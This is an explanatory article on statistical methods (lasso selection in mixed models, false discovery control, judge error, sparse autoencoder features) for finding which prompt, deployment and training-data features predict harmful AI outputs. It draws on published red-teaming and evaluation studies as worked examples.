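# Finding Which Training-Data and Deployment Features Predict Harmful AI Outputs: Sparse Selection in Mixed Models and the Control of False Discoveries

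## The question and the statistics it needs

Sparse selection in a mixed model is a statistical method for finding the few features, out of many measured, that help predict an outcome when the observations come in clusters. Here the outcome is a harmful output, meaning a response from an AI model that a human or automated judge labels as harmful under a stated rule. A candidate feature can be any measured property of a prompt, a deployment setting, a training example or a training run, such as the length of the system prompt, whether the model can search the web, or how much forum text was in its fine-tuning data. The method's components come from general statistics. Researchers have tried several of them on AI systems, but no published study appears to have applied the whole method to harmful outputs.

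The typical user would be a developer with a log of responses, some of them harmful, and several hundred measurements for each. The developer wants a short list of features worth investigating, most of which do predict harmful responses.

Researchers have already worked on versions of this problem. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, fitted a mixed model to 22,500 simulated attacks on language models to learn which of a handful of properties of the attackers' instructions predict success. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), two OpenAI researchers, had far more candidates to consider in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*. They looked inside models that gave bad answers, using a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a model's internal activations as many features with few of them active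 at once. Theirs typically has about 2 million features. Most of the statistical difficulty in this subject comes from the number of candidate features.

### Regression, sparsity and groups

Regression predicts an outcome from a weighted sum of features, and the weights are called coefficients. For a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether an output is harmful, the usual choice is logistic regression, where the weighted sum gives the logarithm of the odds of harm. If a feature has a coefficient of 0.20, one more unit of it multiplies the odds of harm by e^0.20, or about 1.22, when the other features stay the same. A coefficient of zero means that the feature adds nothing to the prediction when the other features are included.

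With hundreds of candidates, ordinary regression gives every feature some weight, and much of that weight is noise. Sparsity, the assumption that most of the true coefficients are zero, makes the problem manageable. *Estimation for High-Dimensional Linear Mixed-Effects Models Using ℓ1-Penalization* (Schelldorfer, Bühlmann and van de Geer, 2010) gives a rough condition for accurate estimation. In its simplest form, the number of relevant features times the logarithm of the number of candidates must be much smaller than the number of observations, and the features must not be too strongly correlated with one another. Because logarithms grow slowly, the number of observations needed also grows slowly as candidates are added. The lasso exploits sparsity by adding to the regression a penalty on the absolute size of the coefficients, which sets many of them exactly to zero.

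The observations are also clustered. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026) ran 199 harmful prompts through four models in six languages under five framings, which makes 120 responses per prompt. Responses to the same prompt resemble one another, and Garg and colleagues warn that treating them as independent would understate the standard errors, the usual measure of how far an estimate is likely to miss. Observations that share a source, such as a prompt, model, training run or judge, form a group.

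A mixed model has terms for both the features and the groups. A fixed effect is the coefficient of a feature, which the analyst assumes to be the same in every group. A random effect is a group's own deviation from the average, which the analyst treats as a draw from a distribution and whose variance the fitting procedure estimates. With 500 features and a yes-or-no outcome, the equation is

log[p / (1 − p)] = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + β₅₀₀x₅₀₀ + b

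where p is the probability of a harmful output, the x's are the features, the β's are the fixed effects and b is the random effect of the group that the response belongs to. If one template provokes harm unusually often for reasons nobody measured, b can absorb much of the excess. Without b, the excess would tend to land on whichever features happen to be common in that template.

### A constructed example

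In an invented example, a developer has 4,000 responses, 20 from each of 200 prompt families, where a family is a set of prompts that share one template. The developer has measured 500 candidate features. Ten are relevant, meaning that their true coefficients differ from zero, and 490 are irrelevant. With real data, nobody knows which features are relevant or how many there are. The example specifies both so that we can count the mistakes.

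The problem looks easy by the rough condition above, because ten times the logarithm of 500 is about 62, far below 4,000. It looks harder if 62 should instead be compared with the number of families, which is 200.

Suppose the developer tests each feature separately at the 5% level, keeping those with a p-value below 0.05. The p-value is the probability of seeing an association at least as strong as the observed one if the feature had no real association with harmful outputs. An irrelevant feature passes one time in twenty, so on average 490 × 0.05 = 24.5 of the 490 irrelevant features pass. If all ten relevant features also pass, the list has 34.5 entries on average, and 24.5 / 34.5, or about 71%, of the findings are false.

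That estimate is optimistic, because the false share rises to about 83% if only half of the relevant features pass. The figure of 24.5 is also correct only if the p-values are valid. They would not be valid if the developer ignored the prompt families, because the standard errors would then be too small.

Genetics has the same problem on a larger scale. In *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, Ioannidis (2005) describes a hypothetical search through 100,000 gene variants for about ten that affect the risk of schizophrenia, with a 60% chance of detecting each. At the 5% level, the search would be expected to produce six true findings and about 5,000 false ones. A variant that just passes the test has roughly a 0.12% chance of being real, which is twelve times higher than before the study but still very low.

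### Error rates and power

A false discovery is a selected feature that has no association with the outcome once the other features are taken into account. The two common ways to limit false discoveries suit different purposes.

The family-wise error rate is the probability of making at least one false discovery. Hemerik (2026), in *Multiple Testing*, shows how quickly it grows with the number of tests. With m independent tests at level α and no real effects, it equals 1 − (1 − α)^m. For the 490 irrelevant features at the 5% level, this probability is nearly 1. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the level by the number of tests. Here it would require a p-value below 0.05 / 500 = 0.0001 and would reduce the expected number of false discoveries from 24.5 to 0.049.

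The false discovery rate is the expected share of false discoveries among the selected features. *Bringing Closure to False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) defines this share as the number of false discoveries divided by the number of discoveries, or by one if there are no discoveries. The share is zero when the list has no mistakes and at most one otherwise, so the false discovery rate can never exceed the family-wise error rate, and limiting it is a weaker requirement. A developer who plans to follow up every finding with an experiment can probably accept one false lead in ten, but should want stricter control before telling a supplier that its data made the model harmful.

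Being stricter about false discoveries tends to reduce power, the share of the truly relevant features that a procedure finds. (Hemerik defines power as the average of this share over repeated samples.) A procedure that selects nothing makes no false discoveries but has no power. Any comparison of methods needs to report both false discoveries and power, because reporting only one can easily make a method look good.

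### Why the selected effects look too large

Even if every feature the developer selects is relevant, the estimated effects are too large on average, because the developer uses the same data to select the features and estimate their effects.

Suppose a relevant feature has a true coefficient of 0.20 and its estimate has a standard error of 0.10. To pass at the 5% level, the estimate must be at least 0.196 (1.96 standard errors) from zero. About half of all possible samples give an estimate above that threshold, and the developer reports only those estimates. Their average is 0.28 rather than 0.20 because it leaves out the lower estimates from samples where the feature failed the test.

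van Zwet and Cator (2020), in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*, proved that this always happens to an unbiased, normally distributed estimate, and that the relative exaggeration gets worse as power falls. Their formula makes it possible to work out both thresholds from the example. The table assumes that all ten relevant features are like the one just described, and that the tests are independent.

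| | Test at 5% | Test at 0.01% (Bonferroni) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected false discoveries among 490 | 24.5 | 0.049 |
| Chance of at least one false discovery | over 99.99% | about 5% |
| Expected relevant features found, out of 10 | 5.2 | 0.3 |
| Average estimate of a true 0.20, when selected | 0.28 | 0.43 |

The strict test nearly eliminates false discoveries, but it misses almost every relevant feature, and when it does find one, the estimated coefficient is more than double the true value. Van Zwet and Cator make the same point about corrections for multiple testing in genomics. When power is 50% or less, a 95% confidence interval around a significant estimate contains the true value less than 95% of the time.

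These conditions are common. *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020) reports that the median power of randomised clinical trials is 0.13, and that at this power a significant result overstates the effect by a factor of about 2.9. Picking the strongest candidate causes a similar problem, which *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) describes as especially bad when many candidates are close to the top. A developer who ranks features by estimated effect is therefore partly ranking them by luck, and forecasts based on those estimates would probably overstate how much harm a fix would prevent.

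van Zwet and Cator's own remedy is shrinkage, which pulls estimates towards zero by an amount that depends on how large effects in the field usually are. Under their assumptions it removes the exaggeration, but somebody has to supply a believable distribution of effects, and for harmful outputs it is hard to say where that would come from.

### Three meanings of "drive"

Once there is a short list, the temptation is to say that its features drive harmful outputs. That could mean any of the following:

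- **The feature predicts harm.** Responses with web search switched on are harmful more often than responses without it.
- **The feature predicts harm given the other features.** The difference remains among responses that are alike in topic, language, user type and everything else on the list.
- **Changing the feature changes harm.** If the developer switched web search off, fewer responses would be harmful.

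Neither of the two predictive claims implies the other. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example of each being true without the other. In one, the outcome occurs when exactly one of two independent coin flips comes up heads. Either coin alone is useless as a predictor, but the two together predict the outcome perfectly. (A regression like the one above would also miss this, because a weighted sum of the features has no term for their combination. The developer would have to add the product of the two features as a candidate.) In the other example, one feature determines the outcome and another is a noisy copy of it. The copy predicts well by itself but adds nothing once the original is available.

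The figure of 24.5 false discoveries assumed that none of the 490 irrelevant features was associated with harm even on its own. Suppose instead that 40 of them were close copies of relevant features, and that all 40 passed their separate tests. The expected number of false discoveries would be 40 + 450 × 0.05 = 62.5, and about 86% of the list would be false even if all ten relevant features were found. No correction for the number of tests would fix this, because the copies really do predict harm. The developer wants to know which features predict harm after accounting for the others, and can test this by putting all the features in one regression. The result then depends on which other features the developer measured. If the original were missing from the data, its copy would count as a genuine discovery.

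A better regression alone cannot support the claim about changing a feature. *Searching for consistent associations with a multi-environment knockoff filter* (2021) states that testing whether a feature helps predict the outcome, given the other features, also tests whether it causes the outcome if, roughly, any unmeasured causes of the outcome are unrelated to the feature given the measured ones. The web-search case may not meet this condition, because users who switch search on may also be more determined to get something dangerous, and the log does not record determination.

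An experiment can settle whether changing a highly ranked feature changes the output, and sometimes it barely does. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, gave a language model the words "In Turkey, people commonly speak" and ranked its internal features by their association with the answer. Deleting the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while deleting the 23rd-ranked feature raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. They chose this example after the fact to illustrate a pattern in their wider results, so it is weak evidence of how often rankings fail, but it shows that the strongest predictor on a list can be a poor choice of feature to change.

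## Measuring harmful outputs and the candidate features

The regression in the constructed example needs a table with 4,000 rows, one column for whether each response was harmful, and 500 columns of features. To build it, the developer has to decide what each row represents, who labels the harm and which features to measure. Mistakes in the table affect which features are selected, because the later steps treat the table as correct.

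### What a row is

In the example, a row is one response. It could also be a prompt, with the share of harmful responses as the outcome, or a whole conversation, which makes more sense if harm builds up over several turns. Units can also be smaller than a response, as in *BEHAVIORBOX* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025), which compares language models word by word. Tjuatja and Neubig considered units from a token (the word fragment a model generates at each step) up to a document, and chose words partly because tokens are harder for people to interpret and partly for engineering convenience.

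Smaller units give more rows but not always more information. A dataset of 4,000 responses from five deployments, each with its own system prompt, still contains only five system prompts. If the developer splits a harmful response into sentences and copies the label to each, many harmless sentences will be labeled harmful.

### How judge error gets into the selected set

Having people label every response is expensive, so the judge is often another language model. Suppose that careful human reviewers applying the same rule as the judge would call 1% of responses harmful. Suppose also that the judge flags 95% of these harmful responses (its sensitivity) and passes 98% of the harmless ones (its specificity).

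Out of 100,000 responses, 1,000 are harmful and the judge flags 950 of them. It also flags 2% of the 99,000 harmless responses, which is 1,980. Only 950 of the 2,930 flagged responses, or about 32%, are harmful, even though the judge classifies about 98% of all responses correctly. If 10% of responses were harmful, 84% of the judge's flags would be correct. At 1%, the judge would have to leave almost 99.9% of harmless responses unflagged for 90% of its flags to be correct.

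Random false flags would mostly hide real effects, but a feature that predicts the judge's mistakes is a bigger problem. Suppose half of the responses contain medical vocabulary, which is unrelated to real harm, but the judge wrongly flags 3% of harmless medical responses and 1% of other harmless responses. The judge's average specificity is still 98%. Suppose also that a second feature, present in half of the responses, doubles the real rate of harm from 0.67% to 1.33% and doesn't affect the judge's accuracy. The last two columns of the table show how many standard errors we expect each coefficient to be from zero if we ignore the prompt families.

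| | Odds ratio | 4,000 responses | 100,000 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature that doubles real harm, perfect judge | 2.01 | 2.1 | 10.4 |
| The same feature, imperfect judge | 1.24 | 1.2 | 5.8 |
| Medical vocabulary, imperfect judge | 2.06 | 3.6 | 18.2 |

A test at the 5% level requires an estimate at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, or 3.89 with the Bonferroni correction for 500 features. At the 5% level with 4,000 responses, the developer would probably miss the real effect and select medical vocabulary. Collecting more responses would only make the mistaken selection more certain. Correcting for the number of tests would not help, as with the close copies of relevant features.

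### Evidence from automated annotation

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often labelling errors change the result of a hypothesis test. They had 18 language models label texts for 37 social science tasks, including the detection of hate speech and misinformation, using five to seven prompts per task. They then used these labels to test 2,361 hypotheses about whether a label was more common in one group of texts than in another, and compared the conclusions with those from human labels.

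The best models led to wrong conclusions about 31% of the time and the smallest about 50%. These figures give equal weight to errors on hypotheses with and without an effect in the human labels. With GPT-4o as the annotator, 26% of the hypotheses with no significant effect in the human labels came out significant, compared with 8% for purely random labels. This suggests that the models' errors were related to the groups being compared, as in the medical example.

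Accurate labels didn't reliably prevent wrong conclusions. Baumann and colleagues scored the labels with F1, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of true cases found. In one task, some instances had an F1 of 93% but still led to wrong conclusions half the time.

Researchers could manipulate many of the results through their choice of model and prompt. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no effect, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant result. For 68.3% of those with an effect, at least one combination produced a significant effect in the opposite direction.

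Baumann and colleagues kept the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, at zero, so their results cover only the choice of model and prompt. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) varied the model, prompt and temperature while labelling the safety of 141 responses. Disagreement between judges about particular responses accounted for 43.9% of the variance, while prompt wording and temperature each accounted for less than 5%. Temperature therefore seems to matter less than the choice of judge, although the experiment did not test whether temperature changes which features a regression would select.

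The 31% figure probably overstates the problem somewhat. Baumann and colleagues treated the significance test on human labels as correct, so a p-value that moved from 0.049 to 0.051 counted as an error, and errors were most common near the 0.05 threshold. Current judges are also better than GPT-4o. But better models may not remove the problem, because using a 70-billion-parameter Llama model instead of an 8-billion-parameter one reduced the risk by only five percentage points.

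Human labels are the obvious protection against false positives. In the same study, a regression on 100 human labels kept false positives to around 10%, compared with 30–40% when the researchers mixed human and model labels without correction. That result is hard to reproduce when harm is rare, because a random sample of 100 responses would contain about one harmful response on average.

A developer could instead send flagged responses to human reviewers more often than unflagged ones, and record each response's probability of being chosen. Design-based supervised learning, one of the methods that Baumann and colleagues tested, uses these probabilities to correct the regression for the judge's errors, provided every response had some chance of human review. These corrections reduced false positives to the intended rate but increased the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points.

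### Where candidate features come from

The simplest candidates are logged settings, which are usually accurate but include only what somebody thought to record.

Annotation can add properties of the text, such as whether the user claims to be a doctor. If a language model does the annotating, it makes the same kinds of error as a judge. Using one model to label both the feature and the harm is especially risky, because a single misreading can cause errors in both labels and create an association between them.

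Sparse autoencoders can supply features that nobody has thought of. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used them to propose differences between models' responses, such as GPT-OSS-120B's tendency to present information in tables. *Position* (2025) argues for using autoencoders to discover unknown concepts, and says that many other methods are available for known ones. A developer who suspects a particular feature should probably measure it directly.

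### Generating hypotheses with a sparse autoencoder

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) developed a procedure that takes labelled texts and generates short written hypotheses about what predicts the label. They tried it on news headlines (labelled by which of two versions got more clicks), restaurant reviews (by star rating) and US congressional speeches (by the speaker's party). A developer could use prompts or responses as the texts and harm as the label.

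The procedure first turns each text into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning. It then trains a sparse autoencoder on the embeddings. For the speeches, the autoencoder had 4,096 features, of which at most 32 could be active for any one text. This training uses no labels, although Movva and colleagues did use them to choose the autoencoder's size.

The lasso then selects features by finding the coefficients that minimise

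prediction error + λ(|β₁| + |β₂| + … + |β₄₀₉₆|)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. A larger λ usually leaves fewer nonzero coefficients, and Movva and colleagues searched for a value that left exactly 20. Because they fixed this number in advance, the lasso would return 20 features even if none of the 4,096 had any real association with the outcome.

The selected features have no names yet. To name each one, Movva and colleagues gave GPT-4o ten texts that activated it strongly and ten that activated it weakly, and asked for a concept that distinguished the two groups. They generated three descriptions per feature and kept the one that best matched its activations. The wording can matter a great deal. In a separate experiment on the reviews, one description of a feature, about billing and refund disputes, explained 10% of the variation in ratings, while a vaguer description of the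 same feature, about management responding to complaints, explained only 0.3%.

The final test used texts held out from the earlier steps. GPT-4o-mini marked which of the 20 descriptions applied to each text, and one regression predicted the outcome from all 20. A hypothesis passed if its p-value was below 0.05 / 20 = 0.0025. Across the three datasets, 45 of the 60 hypotheses passed, compared with 24, 23 and 20 for three rival methods.

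The held-out test is the main reason to take those 45 seriously, and it works only if the held-out texts are separate from the training texts. Movva and colleagues allowed no identical headlines across the training and held-out sets, and kept all excerpts from one speech in the same set. A developer would need to keep each prompt family in one set. The regression also assumes that the held-out texts are independent, which would be wrong for responses that share a template. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) points out that the selection step can use any statistical model, and adds other measured variables to it. That step could also use a lasso with random effects.

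Rare harm creates another difficulty, because a description only approximates its feature. Let S be the absolute difference in the average outcome between texts with and without a property. For outcomes between 0 and 1, Movva and colleagues proved that

S(description) ≥ S(feature) − δ

where δ measures how badly the description fits and is at least one minus the lower of its precision and recall. Precision here is how often the feature is active when the description applies, and recall is how often the description applies when the feature is active. If a feature raises the rate of harm from 1% to 5%, S is 0.04. If its description has 80% precision and recall, δ is at least 0.2, so the bound allows the description to have no association with harm at all. The description may still predict harm, but a good match to the feature does not guarantee it, and the developer has to test the description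 itself.

### Whether autoencoders find the same features

A developer who trained the autoencoder again might get a different list of candidates. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same language model and the same data, changing only the random starting values. They counted a feature as shared if its closest counterpart in the other autoencoder had similar weights. Two autoencoders for the small Pythia 160M model, with about 33,000 features each, shared 42% of them. Two for Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features each, shared 30%. When they trained nine autoencoders for Pythia 160M, about 35% of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the others. Some of these unshared features had clear descriptions, so they weren't all noise.

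An autoencoder can reconstruct a model's activations well without having reproducible features. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on small amounts of data with ones trained on 500 million tokens. In one design, an autoencoder trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed the activations almost as well as one trained on 500 million, but only 2% of the features matched closely between the two. With 50 million tokens, 29% did.

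Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) report more encouraging results in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. Like Movva and colleagues, they trained autoencoders on text embeddings. In autoencoders with roughly 4,000 features, about 70% of the features had matches in every larger autoencoder they trained, up to 131,072 features. Autoencoders trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their features.

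Peng and colleagues theorize that autoencoders recover the most common features first and add rarer ones as they grow. If so, a small autoencoder trained on ordinary traffic could give a stable list of features that leaves out the unusual requests a developer most wants to know about. The firing frequencies Paulo and Belrose report fit this theory only loosely. The least often active features tended to be unique to one autoencoder, but many features that were active often were also unique to one.

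Different autoencoders may divide up much the same information in different ways. Ghosh and colleagues cite work by Gerasimov and others in which the unstable features had little predictive signal and fell into groups that were reproducible as a whole. If autoencoders do differ in this way, two of them might predict harm equally well but give the developer different lists. Any guarantee about false discoveries would apply to each list separately and would not imply that the lists agree. Training several autoencoders and looking for descriptions that recur would be a sensible check.

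### Rare outcomes

At a 1% rate of harm, the developer's 4,000 responses contain about 40 harmful ones. For a feature present in half of the responses, the standard error of the coefficient is then about 0.32, well above the true coefficient of 0.20 that the relevant features had in the earlier example. If half of the responses were harmful, the standard error would be about 0.06, and matching that at a 1% rate would take about 25 times as many responses. Ten times the logarithm of 500 is about 62, which is much smaller than the total number of responses but larger than the number of harmful ones.

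The problem is worse for rare features. A feature present in 2% of the responses appears in 80 of them. Even if it doubled the rate of harm to 2%, there would be about a one in five chance that none of the 80 was harmful. If none was, ordinary logistic regression would have no finite estimate for the feature's coefficient, because the fit keeps improving as the coefficient goes towards minus infinity. The lasso's penalty keeps the estimate finite, but the lasso would probably drop the feature.

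Keeping all the harmful responses and only a sample of the harmless ones reduces computation. In ordinary logistic regression, this sampling changes the intercept without biasing the other coefficients, but that isn't exactly true in mixed models. Testing with hazardous prompts produces more harmful responses, which sampling can't do, but the selected features may then predict harm only among hazardous prompts.

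### Near-duplicates and candidates chosen after the outcomes

Autoencoders often produce several features for the same idea. In Movva and colleagues' restaurant results, five of the 15 significant hypotheses were complaints about staff, including separate ones for "rude or aggressive" and "rude or unprofessional" behaviour. Counting these as five discoveries exaggerates how much the analysis found.

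Near-duplicates also make selection unstable. If two features have a correlation of 0.95, including both in a regression makes each coefficient's standard error about 3.2 times larger than if they were uncorrelated. The lasso often keeps one and drops the other, and a slightly different sample could reverse the choice. The developer can merge near-duplicates before selection, without using the outcomes, and then report each cluster as one finding.

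Using the outcomes to choose candidate features, then testing those features on the same data, can produce many false discoveries. Suppose a developer has 5,000 independent autoencoder features, none of them relevant, and keeps the 20 most strongely associated with harm. A threshold of 0.05 / 20 = 0.0025 accounts for the 20 tests but not for the search through 5,000 features. About 5,000 × 0.0025 = 12.5 of the original features would pass that threshold by chance, and they would nearly always be among the 20. If the developer tested the same 20 features on new data, the expected number of false discoveries would be 20 × 0.0025 = 0.05.

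Researchers can easily do this kind of screening without noticing. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) keeps the 16 to 256 features whose averages differ most between two classes of text, then runs a lasso on them. This is a reasonable way to propose hypotheses, but ordinary p-values from the same data would be too small. A developer who reads the harmful responses before listing features to measure is also screening, though informally. Tjuatja and Neubig's method uses the outcome even earlier, because its autoencoder's input includes the probabilities that the two models assign to each word. This helps the method find differences in performance, but testing the resulting features against those same differences would be circular.

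The developer can avoid the problem by testing on new data, as Movva and colleagues did, or by fixing the list before looking at any outcomes. Carlson (2025), in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, fixes the list in advance by using an autoencoder already trained on other text. The method tests all of the autoencoder's roughly 10,000 features, corrects for the full number of tests, and generates descriptions only for the features that pass.

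## What random effects correct when prompts, models and judges repeat

The developer's 4,000 responses come from only 200 prompt families, so they carry less information than 4,000 unrelated responses would. A random effect for the family corrects the standard errors for this. It doesn't fix every problem that grouping causes, and a developer who adds only this correction can still select many features that don't matter.

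### The model for a score and for a yes-or-no label

Suppose first that the judge gives each response a harm score on a continuous scale. For response i in family j, the mixed model is

y_ij = β₀ + β₁x_ij1 + … + β₅₀₀x_ij500 + b_j + e_ij

where b_j is the family's deviation from the average and e_ij is whatever is peculiar to that one response. The analyst treats the b's as draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance σ_b², and the e's as draws from another with variance σ_e². Two responses from the same family share b_j, so their scores are correlated even after the features are accounted for. Statisticians call this the intraclass correlation:

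ρ = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_e²)

It is zero if families don't differ and one if all the responses in a family deviate by the same amount.

For a label of harmful or harmless, the model is the logistic one introduced earlier. The log-odds, log[p_ij / (1 − p_ij)], replace y_ij on the left, and e_ij disappears from the right because the model already treats the label as random, with probability p_ij of being harmful. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, write the model in an equivalent form, where each response has a hidden score equal to the right-hand side plus random noise and is labelled harmful when that score is above zero. The noise has a fixed variance of π²/3, or about 3.29, so the intraclass correlation on the log-odds scale is σ_b² / (σ_b² + 3.29).

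A family variance of 0.82 gives an intraclass correlation of 0.20 on the log-odds scale, but the correlation between the labels themselves depends on how common harm is. It would be about 0.15 if half of all responses were harmful and about 0.012 if 1% were. Shares of variance also change with the scale. The 44% share that Messing attributed to judges disagreeing about particular responses becomes 87% on the log-odds scale.

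The coefficients in the logistic version compare responses within the same family. The corresponding effect across all families is smaller. If σ_b² were 3.67, a coefficient of 0.20 within a family would correspond to about 0.13 across all families.

### Nested and crossed groups

Groups are nested when each member of one belongs to a single member of another, as when each prompt belongs to one template. They are crossed when the members combine freely, as when several judges label the responses of several models. A developer with both kinds can add a random effect for each source:

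log-odds of harm = features + b(family) + c(model) + d(judge)

Hardy and colleagues needed both nested and crossed random effects to analyze 29,923 attempts by AI agents at tasks. Each task belonged to one benchmark, so tasks were nested within benchmarks. The 54 models were partly crossed with 13 scaffolds, the software that gives a model tools and turns its output into actions. They also included random effects for combinations, since a model may do unusually well in one scaffold.

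With crossed groups, each source of variation averages out only over its own members. In a balanced design, the variance of the overall average includes σ²(family) divided by the number of families and σ²(judge) divided by the number of judges. Adding families reduces the family term but not the judge term, so the results of a study with 10,000 families and one judge still fully reflect that judge's peculiarities.

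### What happens when the developer ignores the families

Take the average of m responses from one family, each with variance σ². Its variance involves m variances and m(m − 1) covariances of ρσ², all divided by m², which comes to

(σ² / m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The part in square brackets is the design effect, the factor by which grouping inflates the variance. In the constructed example, m is 20, and I assume ρ is 0.2 for the labels themselves.

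The design effect is then 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8. For a feature that is constant within a family, such as a property of the template, the 4,000 responses provide as much information as about 833 independent ones. The usual standard error is therefore too small by a factor of √4.8, or about 2.2.

Features that vary within families are less affected. If a feature's own intraclass correlation is ρₓ, the design effect for its coefficient is 1 + (m − 1)ρρₓ. The table applies this formula to the 490 irrelevant features, assuming in each row that they are all of the kind listed there and that the developer tests them one at a time.

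| How the feature varies | Design effect | False discoveries at 5% | False discoveries at 0.01% (Bonferroni) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant within each family (ρₓ = 1) | 4.8 | 182 | 37 |
| Half between families, half within (ρₓ = 0.5) | 2.9 | 122 | 11 |
| Unrelated to family (ρₓ = 0) | 1.0 | 24.5 | 0.05 |
| Same mix in every family | 0.8 | 14 | 0.01 |

In the top row, a test that should reject 5% of the time rejects 37% of the time. The Bonferroni correction still leaves 37 false discoveries instead of 0.05, because it relies on correct p-values and a reported p-value of 0.0001 is really about 0.076 here. To get back to 0.05 false discoveries, the developer would have to require a reported p-value below about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁷. Finding that threshold would require estimating ρ first, and using it would discard nearly every real effect among features that vary within families.

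Collecting more responses from the same families produces more false discoveries. With 100 responses per family instead of 20, the table would have 20,000 rows, worth about 962 independent ones for a feature that is constant within families. The uncorrected test would reject 67% of the time. Responses from these 200 families can never be worth more than 200 / 0.2 = 1,000 independent ones, however many the developer collects, so adding new families would help much more.

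A mixed model gives roughly the right standard errors, which can show that an analysis has less power than it appeared to have. If a relevant coefficient of 0.20 had an uncorrected standard error of 0.10, the correct one for a feature that is constant within families would be 0.22. Power at the 5% level would then be 15%, rather than the 52% implied by the uncorrected standard error.

### How large the variances are in practice

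*Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (Van Doren and Ford, 2025), one of the data company Appen's studies of harmful outputs, used 726 attack prompts written by 26 people. The prompts covered 363 scenarios, each in a text-only version and a version with an image. Van Doren and Ford sent every prompt to four models and collected 47,408 harm ratings from 17 annotators. Their logistic mixed model had crossed random effects, with estimated variances of 3.67 for prompts and 0.43 for annotators.

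As probabilities, these numbers mean that if an attack succeeds 10% of the time with an average prompt, it would succeed about 43% of the time with a prompt one standard deviation above average. An annotator one standard deviation more severe than average would raise that 10% to only about 18%. The intraclass correlation for two annotators rating responses to the same prompt is about 0.50 on the log-odds scale.

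Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, put the same prompts to four newer models and analysed all 82,256 ratings from both studies together. The prompt variance was 2.32 and the annotator variance was 0.36. This is weak confirmation, because more than half of the ratings came from the first study and the fitting algorithm did not fully converge. Both studies used prompts designed to elicit harmful outputs, and the variances could be quite different for ordinary traffic.

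Van Doren and Ford's results also show the design effect. Every model received every prompt, so the comparisons between models have standard errors of about 0.07. Each scenario used only one attack strategy, so the comparison between role play and adding noise to the prompt has a larger standard error of 0.41. This comparison effectively depends on about 160 scenarios, even though there are tens of thousands of ratings. If Van Doren and Ford had treated the ratings as independent, its standard error would have been roughly 0.04.

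Mixed models are also increasingly used in ordinary capability testing. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, applied them to 22 language models on three benchmarks in work for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the work, compares two sets of questions on which a group of models averaged about 83%. On word problems about small tables, models were fairly consistent when they repeated a question, and most of the variation was between questions. On questions about logical validity, models were less consistent when they repeated a question, and there was less variation between questions. Repeating a question would therefore add less information for the table problems than for the logic questions, a difference that the average scores don't show.

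### Groupings the developer leaves out

A random effect corrects only for the grouping it represents. Messing simulated studies that scored every item with one randomly chosen prompt wording, judge and temperature, then calculated a 95% confidence interval for the average score as if the items were the only source of error. The interval contained the true average 45% of the time with 20 items, but only 5% of the time with 2,000, because adding items narrowed the interval without reducing the error from the choice of wording, judge and temperature.

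Messing then added the missing sources one at a time. Using three wordings, with a random effect for wording, brought coverage to about 52%. Adding three judges brought it to about 84%, and adding three temperatures brought it to roughly the intended 95%. Messing had set the three sources to similar sizes so that each step would be visible, so these figures don't estimate how far coverage falls short for real intervals.

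Each step in the simulation needed new data as well as a new term in the model. If one judge labelled all 4,000 of the developer's responses, the developer cannot use a random effect to estimate how another judge would have labelled them.

Even careful work can overlook a grouping. In the data of Ford, Van Doren and Dix, each response received about 14 ratings, but the statistical model had random effects only for prompts and annotators. Each response also has its own effect, which all its ratings share. If these response effects had a variance of 1 on the log-odds scale, including them would raise the standard error for comparing two models on one version of the prompts from 0.07 to about 0.10.

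The random effects so far shift every response in a group by the same amount. Letting a feature's effect differ between groups requires a random slope, a group-specific deviation in the feature's coefficient. For example, in Van Doren and Ford's results, the coefficient for using text alone rather than an image was 2.39 for GPT-4o, 1.16 for Claude Sonnet 3.5, 0.18 for Pixtral 12B and −1.00 for Qwen VL Plus. The average is 0.68, but if the four models are a sample from a wider population, its standard error is about 0.72. The data therefore give strong evidence about these four models but almost none about whether text-only attacks work better on models in general. In the follow-up, the coefficient for GPT-5 was close to zero.

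### Few groups

A developer may have thousands of prompts but only four models or three judges, and a variance estimated from so few groups is very imprecise. With four groups, a 95% interval for the variance would run from about a third of the estimate to 14 times it, even if each group's deviation were known exactly. With 200 groups, it would run from 0.83 to 1.23 times the estimate. Messing found that intervals based on as few as three prompt wordings had 80–90% coverage instead of 95%. Setting the intervals from the spread of results across datasets simulated from the fitted model restored the intended coverage.

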